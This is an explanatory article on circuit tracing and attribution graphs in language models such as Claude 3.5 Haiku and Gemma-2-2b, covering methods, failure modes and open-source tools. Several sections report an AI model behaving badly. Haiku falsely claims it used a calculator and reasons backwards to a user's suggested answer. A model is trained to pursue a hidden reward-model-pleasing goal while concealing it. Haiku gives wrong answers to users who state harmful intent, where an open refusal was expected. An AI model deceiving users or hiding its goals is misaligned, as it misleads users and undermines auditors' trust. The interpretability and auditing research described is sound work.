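|---|---|---|---|
| $\lfloor 5\sqrt{0.64} \rfloor$ | 4 | the square root is 0.8 | the square root of 64 gives 8 |
| $\lfloor 5\cos(23423) \rfloor$ | none | a calculator gives −0.8939 | no visible calculation |
| $\lfloor 5\cos(23423) \rfloor$ | 4 | the cosine is about 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 gives 0.8 |

For the square root, the step Haiku wrote matches the graph. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so the right answer to both cosine problems is 3. Haiku answered −5 without a suggestion and 4 with one.

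Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false. It is harder to show that Haiku did no calculation at all, because a graph captures only part of the model's computation. Even if Haiku guessed, it could have used some knowledge of cosines, which are often close to 1 or −1. For a random angle, the cosine is at least 0.8 in absolute value about 41 per cent of the time.

The graph gives stronger evidence that Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggestion. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes the digit 8. The 5 comes partly from the problem and partly from Haiku's earlier sentence about multiplying by 5. The researchers suppressed the five groups of features in this path one at a time. Each suppression cut the probability of 8 from 67 per cent to 9 per cent or less, and in three cases the most likely digit became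 4, the number the user had suggested.

They also varied the suggested answer. When the user suggested 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and confirmed the user's answer. The correct answer is 3, so in that case Haiku reached it from a wrong cosine, and someone checking only the final answer would have missed the problem. On the square root problem, its final answer was 4 whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes described its own correct calculation as mistaken along the way.

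Behavioural tests can show, without looking inside a model, that a hint influenced its answer but didn't appear in its reasoning. In a separate test of this kind, Anthropic measured how often models acknowledge in their reasoning that they used a hint. When the hint involved unauthorised access to information, a Claude model acknowledged it 41 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 19 per cent. The graph for the cosine problem also shows how the hint influenced Haiku's answer, through a division by 5 that Haiku never wrote down.

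The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, which may depend on which tokens its attention heads attended to. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method would work for someone who didn't know what to look for.

### A model trained to hide a goal

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had made a variant of Haiku with a hidden goal concerning reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The team wrote fictional documents about an Oxford University study that had discovered odd biases in reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the team invented 52 biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it is completely inappropriate.

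The team first trained Haiku to predict the text of these documents. Then they fine-tuned it to act on some of the biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning any of them. The model also acted more often on the biases left out of fine-tuning. This suggests it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models as well as the specific behaviours it was fine-tuned on.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate CLT with 10 million features for this model. The CLT's training data included the fictional documents but no dialogues between a user and an assistant. In that data, one feature was active almost only where a text mentioned the invented study or its biases. The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they presented these as messages to the assistant, but on only one when they presented them as plain text. That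 one was a request for a poem, and poetry is a subject of one of the biases.

Five other features seemed related to the biases. Each was active in 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues and in no more than 3 per cent of the plain texts. Fine-tuning had apparently tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant's role, whatever the conversation was about. The researchers hadn't expected this. They suggest that examining features tied to the assistant could help auditors find a model's most ingrained traits.

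To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers suppressed them at −10×.

| Behaviour | Trained in fine-tuning? | Normal frequency | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising a user who asked about law schools to call 911 if they see a crime | no | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the same user to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |

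The bias features contributed only weakly to the chocolate bias, by contrast. When the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", mostly because of other features, such as those for herbs, that are active in recipes without chocolate and that promoted "chocolate" directly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning gave the model a direct tendency to recommend chocolate, in addition to the general goal. If so, finding the features for a hidden goal wouldn't reveal every way training changed the model's behaviour. But fine-tuning also taught the model to encourage voting, and that behaviour disappeared completely when the researchers suppressed the bias features. Direct training therefore doesn't always create a strong tendency separate from the goal.

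This study is good evidence that attribution graphs can show how a concealed goal affects an answer, but weaker evidence that they would help discover one, because the researchers already knew the goal and the CLT's training data included documents that described it. The researchers leave open whether the method could find a subtler goal that no training document explicitly describes.

*Diff Mining* takes a simpler approach, looking for tokens whose logits changed in fine-tuning. On a model with the same invented biases, these tokens included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. Such a list gives an investigator strong clues to the goal without a transcoder, but it doesn't show how the goal leads to a particular answer.

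### What a safety audit could conclude

Anthropic says that these methods might, with refinement, help identify concerning reasoning that a model's responses don't reveal. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about such audits but warn against overstating how ready the method is. They write that it may catch some problems by luck, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that matters for safety. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, finding no problem would therefore be only weak evidence that none exists.

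Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a dangerous goal becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43.$$

The audit lowers the probability only from 50 to 43 per cent. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the same result would lower it to about 5 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues give no detection rate for attribution graphs. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, which is not the same as the share of dangerous goals the graphs would detect.

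## Why many prompts yield no usable explanation

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this figure is difficult to quantify precisely. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say that even in these, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

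The researchers published neither a list of the prompts nor a criterion for what counted as satisfying, so another team can't use the figure to judge whether its own method does better. They also picked the prompts themselves. The published ones are mostly short and focus on one clear question, so the success rate on ordinary conversations is probably lower. The figure also doesn't measure how often a graph is right, since a graph can be satisfying and still lack mechanistic faithfulness. It does support the modest conclusion that the method usually failed even for the people who built it, using the best transcoder they had, so someone whose first few graphs make no sense hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

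Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one. The 50 per cent from Ameisen and colleagues measures how often the replacement model for the research model 18L picks the same next token as the original. It does not directly indicate whether a person can read a graph, because graphs come from the local replacement model, which always matches the original's output. The other figure is the half of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words, which is a rate for one behaviour in one kind of text.

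Some known causes of failure leave an obvious gap in the graph, but others are harder for a user to notice because they leave a tidy graph that doesn't answer the question.

### Error nodes at the crucial tokens

A graph full of error nodes is the easiest failure to spot. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Haiku for an office macro (a small program inside a document) that would search for passwords. The user had scrambled the spelling and capitals to try to get past the model's safeguards, but Haiku refused. In the graph, features related to refusal are active on the "Assistant:" tokens at the end of the prompt. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace the refusal back far enough to tell whether Haiku deciphered the request or reacted to the strange spelling.

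The cross-layer transcoder was trained on ordinary text, so it reproduces the model's activity poorly on unusual text. Even on ordinary text, it lacks features for some of the concepts the model represents.

To check for this problem, a user can look at the inputs to the features that seem to matter most. If most of the input comes from error nodes, the graph doesn't explain why those features are active. Users can get an earlier warning from the replacement score, and Ameisen and colleagues used their graph scores partly to flag prompts that the method handles badly. But a score covers the whole graph, so it can be decent even when there is a large error at the one token that matters. Better training has helped only a little so far. Zhuo and colleagues raised the average replacement score by 0.04 over a CLT that keeps a fixed number of features in each layer.

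### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which usually keeps them manageable because a large cross-layer transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. But sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature is off. Haiku could name Michael Jordan's sport because other features had suppressed the "can't answer" features. A graph of that answer alone can show what favoured "Basketball", but it omits the suppressed features that could have made the model decline to answer.

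Such a graph looks normal, so the user has to notice that the question is about something that didn't happen, such as why the model didn't refuse. The user can then find a similar prompt on which it did happen and compare the features active on each, as the researchers did with Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many future studies. They also note a drawback. Choosing a pair requires a hypothesis, and a main attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without one.

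They suggest that the search might be automated by switching off active features one at a time and listing the inactive features that come on. This would find features kept inactive by a single other feature. It would miss a feature that two others each suppress strongly enough on their own, because switching off either one would leave it inactive.

### One concept split into many features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also tended to be less general in larger CLTs. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features take over cases that a general feature should cover. For example, this can leave a feature for all U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

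Within one graph, feature splitting appears as a cluster of nodes with nearly the same label and similar edges, and grouping them into a supernode usually deals with it. Splitting is harder to handle across prompts, because the model might use the same mechanism on two prompts whose graphs share few features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they find as a lower bound. To check for splitting, one can rephrase the prompt and compute a second graph. If the labels stay the same but the individual features change, splitting is a likely reason.

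A smaller CLT would have more general features but would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think researchers need a hierarchical design in which broad and narrow features can coexist. They suggest that "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, a recent variant, may help.

### Long prompts and crowded graphs

A prompt ten times as long has about ten times as many active feature nodes and a hundred times as many edges. Many of the extra nodes add little, since the same feature is often active on many neighbouring tokens with similar connections at each, but the researcher still has to check whether any differ.

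Long answers are also hard to explain because the researcher has to decide which output token to study, and the important step may have happened hundreds of tokens earlier.

When tracing fails in this way, the pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes, and no small set of paths accounts for most of the influence. Automated labelling hasn't removed this limit. Birardi has medium confidence in the probe-prompting method for short factual prompts on a small model, and low confidence that it would work on long chains of thought.

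### Graphs that show only copying

The most misleading failures involve attention, because the graph can be short, clean and free of large errors. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to the output and to features for saying "Sally". These edges are accurate, but they don't show why the model picked "Sally" out of all the earlier words. It did so because that word came after an earlier "Aunt".

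Researchers already understood this mechanism in very small models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it and copies that token to the output. Ameisen and colleagues say their graph might even be a step backwards, because earlier methods could explain this mechanism.

The same problem is less obvious in a multiple-choice question. The user asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature active on the tokens following "(B)" and from a direct path from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were crucial. These features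 change where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

A useful check is whether the graph would have looked the same if the model had chosen differently. If the answer had been (C), the only change would probably be that the edges to the output came from features near "(C)". Such a graph shows where the answer came from but not how the model chose it. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

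### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with the method they used on the French antonym prompt, which splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the token that attends (the query) and the token it attends to (the key), the score is

$$s_h = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{h}\, x_k,$$

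where $W_{QK}^{h}$ is a matrix of fixed weights for head $h$. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_h = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{h}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. If the query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature an activation of 3, and the weight in the brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers call these contributions QK attributions (for query and key) and sort them by size. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head.

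The researchers also have to know which heads matter for a given edge. In the original graphs, an edge can span many layers, and information can travel along it by many routes, each through a different combination of heads. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer, there are 17 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual stream) and about two trillion combinations in total. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum over the heads in one layer, and each head's share is called its head loading.

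This solution gives up an advantage of transcoders, because edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. Those edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had also tried two designs that place features on the attention layers themselves, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the new graphs show

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graphs show two steps. At the first "Sally", features for first names make a set of heads attend to the title before the name. These heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", another set of heads attends to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so it attends to "Sally".

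To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only from the attention scores of the heads involved. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. This required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, but less than half as many when the researchers held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed. They suggest that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. The interventions on Haiku's original graphs kept attention frozen, so this compensation couldn't occur there.

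For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found a fairly small group of heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features at any time, and do so more strongly when the model needs to choose an option. They confirmed the role of these features by weakening them on the right option and injecting them on a wrong one. But even with this attention step explained, they couldn't fully work out how Haiku identifies the right option. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, and beyond that point error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

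Other models may not answer such questions in this way. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* uses tests on Llama 3 models to argue against this account. Some of its prompts list the options before the question, so the model can't know which option is right when it reads them. The post considers only attention heads with a large direct effect on the output, and acknowledges that a circuit with "correct answer" features might act indirectly or share heads with another circuit. These tests are a good reason not to generalise from Haiku, but they don't contradict the interventions on Haiku.

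Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare the two colors, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of attention heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The groups pass on different information, which leads to "Yes" or "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer.

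The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently without first computing the sum. In these cases, attention makes the comparison as well as moving information between tokens. The features feeding into the two answers look much alike, so a graph without the heads would not show how the model distinguishes a true statement from a false one.

The method only partly explains why a head attends to a token. A head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so the share "Sally" receives also depends on how the others score. A list of feature pairs can explain why "Sally" scored highly, but a researcher has to inspect the other tokens by hand to see why they scored lower. The analysis also leaves out the effect of position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts and the model had to pick the more recent one.

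### Wrong answers for users who state a harmful purpose

In November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic used QK attributions to study cases where Haiku gives a wrong answer instead of openly refusing. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku answered 62 correctly (48.1 per cent).

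The researchers found that the harmful context mostly hadn't changed what the model treats as true, since the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 per cent of cases. In many cases, the heads that normally select the answer were already attending to the wrong option, which doesn't fit the idea that the model selects the right option as usual and then switches to the other one in its last layers.

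The researchers traced the interference to one feature, which they call "refuse and redirect" because it is active in text where an assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. It interacts with features for harmful content on the options, which lowers the attention scores there, and interacts little with the "correct answer" features. In one of the heads, its interaction with the harmful-content features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs.

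| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, "harm detection" boosted on the wrong option | 81% |

Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some heads in the middle layers worked as well as suppressing it everywhere, which is strong evidence that the feature affects the answer through attention. Haiku scored 48.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. A model that always chose the wrong option would score zero, so the result looks more like a disrupted choice than a consistent strategy of misleading the user.

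The account is incomplete. If harm features on the right option lower its score, removing them should restore the right answer, but this didn't work consistently. The team suggests that the model may detect harm in many layers at once. They also found that the autoencoder's errors interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways they can't yet explain. The base model, before any training as an assistant, answers every question correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They present this work as preliminary, but it shows how much the missing attention patterns can matter, since a graph of the original kind would probably have traced the wrong letter only as far as the wrong option.

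### What the same heads do in other texts

An attention head's role on one prompt can be a poor guide to what it does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying attention heads across a broad sample of text. The researchers applied it to a head that selects multiple-choice answers in Haiku, and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples on which the head was most active. More broadly, the head seems to find the earlier content that the model is about to repeat. In a dialogue, for example, it helps identify the speaker. The researchers think this is a single behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

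Another head does at least three unrelated things. It helps track the width of a line of text, connects the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Based on the features involved, the researchers expected the head to connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. This limit was not apparent from the individual examples.

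In a third head, the name of a country attends more to foreign cities than to its own. The team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and wrongly claim they are all in one country, when one is foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A researcher looking only at the words could not have explained this connection.

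### Why attention is harder to decompose than an MLP

Transcoders break an MLP into features that a person can often name. Luger and colleagues say that researchers don't know how to do the same for an attention layer, and describe four obstacles. Nobody knows what the right units of attention look like in general. A single head can implement several behaviours. Several heads may also share a behaviour, though the researchers have no confirmed example of such sharing in a real language model. Even the right unit may be too complex to describe easily.

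This last obstacle comes from a mathematical difference. An MLP feature reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction. The simplest possible attention head would likewise look for one direction in the query and one in the key, so that query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ would contribute $\alpha_i\beta_j$ to the score. Any two such pairs satisfy

$$(\alpha_1\beta_1)(\alpha_2\beta_2) = (\alpha_1\beta_2)(\alpha_2\beta_1).$$

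If both matched pairs on the left are large, the mixed pairs on the right can't both be small. Kamath and colleagues found a case in Haiku that breaks this rule. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' names match each other, but the mixed pairs contribute little. The heads must therefore make at least two independent comparisons (the matrix has a rank of at least 2). Luger and colleagues hope that most units of attention will need only two to six comparisons, but some may need nearly as many as a whole head can make, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything that complex.

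In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) address this problem by splitting the space that queries and keys share into smaller, interpretable parts. An attention score is high when features in the query and the key line up within one of these parts. They tested the method in a simplified setting before applying it to large language models.

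### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

A more ambitious option is to replace attention layers with sparse, interpretable units, as transcoders do for MLPs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), researchers combined one such design, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. The resulting graph showed the induction mechanism clearly, but the model was too limited for them to find more interesting behaviour. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the Qwen graphs include attention nodes and list the feature pairs that make each node attend to a particular token.

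Luger and colleagues see promise in Lorsa and similar designs but point out that each unit writes only one direction to the residual stream. A copying head can write a different direction for every word it copies, so these designs would split this one behaviour into many units. They also leave the computation of where to attend as complex as before.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 17 November 2026) describes an attempt to replace every attention and MLP layer in GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder, which respectively reproduce queries and keys, the information that attention carries, and the MLP. The query and key transcoders use about 10 to 20 active features per token, so each head has at most about 400 feature pairs for any two tokens. They learn to reproduce the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer from a shared set of features, which could in principle bring together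 a behaviour that several heads share. But each replaced layer adds reconstruction errors, the same difficulty that led Kamath and colleagues to abandon two of their designs.

Another possibility is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer connections between tokens. The researchers trained CLTs for both the original and altered models and measured how much of the attention they needed to account for 90 per cent of an average edge. Explaining the altered model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one comparison, it took five heads, compared with more than forty for the original. These explanations apply only to the altered model, so they would help users of a commercial system only if its developer trained and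 released it in this form.

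## Tracing circuits in open-weight models

Only Anthropic could carry out the Haiku studies, because it keeps Claude's weights private. Since 29 May 2025, anyone has been able to apply the same method to smaller models with public weights, in a web browser or with a few lines of Python on a single GPU.

### What Anthropic released

The release combined circuit-tracer, a library by the Anthropic Fellows Hanna and Piotrowski, with Decode Research's web interface on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin led the Neuronpedia project, and Curt Tigges led the science. Anthropic also published a set of graphs that nobody had analysed yet and invited outsiders to look for circuits in them.

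This was a small project compared with the original research. The methods paper by Ameisen and colleagues has 27 authors, while the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues has four: the two fellows and their mentors, Ameisen and Lindsey. The fellows had a published algorithm to follow and an existing interface for reading graphs. For Gemma-2-2b, they could also use transcoders from Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope project instead of training their own, which would have been the most compute-intensive step.

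Many people tried the tools right away. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia after two weeks. Users took about eight more weeks to add the next 2,000, so curiosity probably drove much of the early use.

Anthropic did not release the weights of Haiku or the research model 18L, or the CLTs it trained for them, but Neuronpedia hosts the graphs from the Haiku paper. Outsiders can check the paper's interpretation of these graphs by following edges, regrouping features and comparing Anthropic's labels with the text examples. They can't compute a graph for a new prompt or repeat the paper's intervention experiments, because both require running the model and reading its internal activity.

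Since then, outsiders have also lost the ability to query Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's own platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired the model there on 19 February 2026, though its partners' cloud services set their own dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again at some point, but this doesn't commit it to publishing their weights.

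### Loading a model and computing a graph

Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer to handle every step except training the transcoders. A user first chooses a model and a set of transcoders for it, and the library loads the two together.

The transcoders can be far larger than the model. One of the fellows' CLTs for Gemma-2-2b has 2.5 million features, or about 98,000 in each of the model's 26 layers. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a full set of decoders contains about

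$$\frac{26 \times 27}{2} \times 98{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \approx 7.9 \times 10^{10}$$

numbers. At two bytes each, that is roughly 160 gigabytes, for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. By default, circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when it needs them, which keeps memory use close to that of the model alone.

Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2b and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. They tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The free GPU on Google Colab has just enough memory for Gemma-2-2b. As of their November 2025 paper, the library was designed for models that fit entirely on one GPU and did not support Apple GPUs. More memory makes the computation faster, because the library can process larger batches and move less data to and from the disk.

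Next, the user enters a prompt. Earlier tools for finding circuits made of sparse features needed a dataset of examples and a measure of performance, while circuit-tracer needs only the one prompt. Its documentation gives these defaults for the command-line version:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Output tokens to explain | the most likely ones, up to 95% of the probability and at most 10 |
| Feature nodes | at most 7,500 |
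| Backward passes per batch | 256 |
| Node threshold for pruning | 0.8 |
| Edge threshold for pruning | 0.98 |

At these settings, a graph that reaches the limit of 7,500 features takes about 30 batches of backward passes. The limit also keeps the table of edges manageable, since doubling the number of features quadruples the number of possible pairs. But on a long prompt, many more features may be active than the limit allows, and the graph then leaves out the less influential ones before pruning begins.

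Hanna and colleagues give no running times. Lin reports a few seconds per graph for Gemma-2-2b on Neuronpedia. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times of a minute or two, which give an idea of what to expect from a 14-billion-parameter model.

A user can also trace something other than a single token's logit, such as the difference between two logits, which helps explain why the model preferred one answer to another. Suppose a feature adds 0.9 to the logit for "Austin" and 0.8 to the logit for "Houston". It has a strong edge to "Austin" in an ordinary graph, but it adds only 0.1 to the difference, so it does little to explain the choice between the two cities.

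### Reading the graph and testing it

After the library prunes the graph, the user opens it in the browser interface that Anthropic's researchers use, then labels and groups the nodes. The URL stores these labels and groups, so the user can share them by copying the link.

To run an intervention, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and a new activation. The new activation is a specific value, not a multiple of the original, so doubling a feature's activity requires looking up its original value first. The library returns the new output and the new activity of the other features. It can also keep an intervention in place while the model generates a longer continuation.

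Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default, so the result depends partly on the transcoder. To test edges as Ameisen and colleagues did, users have to select constrained patching.

Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching when they repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2b. They found "Texas" features in the graph for Dallas and "California" features in the graph for Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they set the Texas features to −4 times their activity and the California features to 10 times theirs, over layers 16 to 21.

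| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44% | 9% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30% |
| San | not in the top five | 11% |

The most likely answer changed as predicted, but less decisively than in Haiku, where "Sacramento" reached 97 per cent with the California features at only twice their usual activity. Gemma-2-2b also gave the original answer a lower probability than Haiku did. The comparison can't separate the effects of the weaker model, the different transcoder and the different choice of features.

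### Doing the same on a website

Neuronpedia lets users follow the same steps without writing code. In June 2025 it could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2b, and users could not yet run interventions from the graph page. It also accepted graphs that researchers had computed elsewhere and saved in a standard format. Goodfire and EleutherAI were among the first to upload theirs.

By August, users could suppress or boost single features and supernodes from the graph page (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). They could also add a feature that wasn't in the graph, such as one for California on the Dallas prompt. The same update added Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, but limited prompts to 64 tokens, which is much shorter than a typical chain of thought. In August 2026, Neuronpedia moved its circuit tracing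 to faster software. According to Lin (2026) in *Introducing: interp-engine*, this lets the site host larger models and accept longer prompts.

The website also supplies automatic labels, which the library alone does not. At first these were poor for output features, because the older labelling method relied mainly on the token where a feature was active, not on what came next. Lin's replacement shows a language model the tokens that a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. For one feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2b, the old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code, and the new one is "cities". In the published graph for the Dallas prompt, the same feature belongs to a supernode that a person labelled "capital cities / say a capital city", so the automatic label gives the right subject but not the more specific role. Lin warns that the new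 method may overlook subtle patterns that extend over longer texts.

### Choosing between PLTs and CLTs

The choice of transcoder affects a graph more than any setting in the library. The first Gemma graphs used Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whereas Anthropic's papers rely on CLTs. On 18L, PLTs gave longer paths and much lower replacement scores than CLTs, though almost the same completeness. These Gemma graphs should therefore have more steps than the Haiku graphs and lose more influence to error nodes. The extra steps are not evidence that Gemma reasons less directly than Claude.

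The published Dallas graph shows the repetition. Its "Texas" supernode consists of six features, all at the word "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. A CLT could probably represent several of them with one feature that writes to many layers. But some of the six may have different functions, and merging those would hide real steps.

Hanna and colleagues write that they used their CLT with 2.5 million features for this example, but they link to a graph that they list on Neuronpedia under Gemma Scope's PLTs. Anyone reproducing the example should check which transcoders they have loaded.

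Gemma-2-2b is a good model for comparing the two designs because the fellows also trained a smaller CLT with 426,000 features. That is about 16,400 per layer, the same width as the Gemma Scope PLTs. With the number of features matched, a difference between the graphs could come from the design or from training, since the two groups used different activation functions and data. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, added a "Remix" button that regenerates a graph with the other type of transcoder. It also added replacement and completeness scores for the full graph and for the part a user has selected.

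A CLT is usually the better choice for a first overview because its graphs have fewer links to interpret. But CLTs can merge a chain of steps into a shortcut, so a PLT graph is a useful check. If the PLT graph contains an intermediate step that the CLT graph lacks, suppressing that step's features in the model can show whether they affect the answer. For most other models, users have to work with whichever type somebody has trained.

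### Which models have transcoders

The documentation for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, lists the following sets.

| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | from Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2-1b | yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters | none listed |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning | none listed |
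| GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI | none listed | yes |

Hansen's CLTs for Qwen 3 also work with the library, and McDougall and colleagues included CLTs in the Gemma Scope 2 release. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes added support for per-layer transcoders with the TopK activation function, which researchers at Meta had trained. Neuronpedia can also generate the OpenMOSS team's graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. Version 0.5.0 of the library on the Python Package Index comes from an outside developer's copy of the code, not the original project.

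The software itself now places few limits on which models users can study. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a version that works with any model in the widely used Transformers library, once the user has written a short description of where the model's parts are. This option, which Gemma 3 requires, is slower, needs more memory, and is still labelled experimental in the documentation.

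The availability of transcoders limits which models can be traced, because the method needs one for every MLP layer. Neuronpedia lists 40 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but for many of them it has only sparse autoencoders. The Llama autoencoder covers a single layer, so it can show what the model represents there but not how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

People who have their own transcoders can upload them with a file that specifies which layers the transcoders read from and write to. They also have to collect text examples for every feature, because nobody could label the nodes without them.

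One of the library's demonstrations applies transcoders trained on the base Gemma-2-2b model to its instruction-tuned version. This avoids training new transcoders, but instruction tuning changes the MLPs and the text the model typically processes, so the transcoders may fit less well. A graph's scores and error nodes give some indication of how much worse the fit is.

By late 2026, Neuronpedia was adding other kinds of tools. According to the menu in *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia's circuit tracer was last updated in April 2026, though Neuronpedia thanked Hanna in July for keeping the library up to date.

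### The joint report of August 2025

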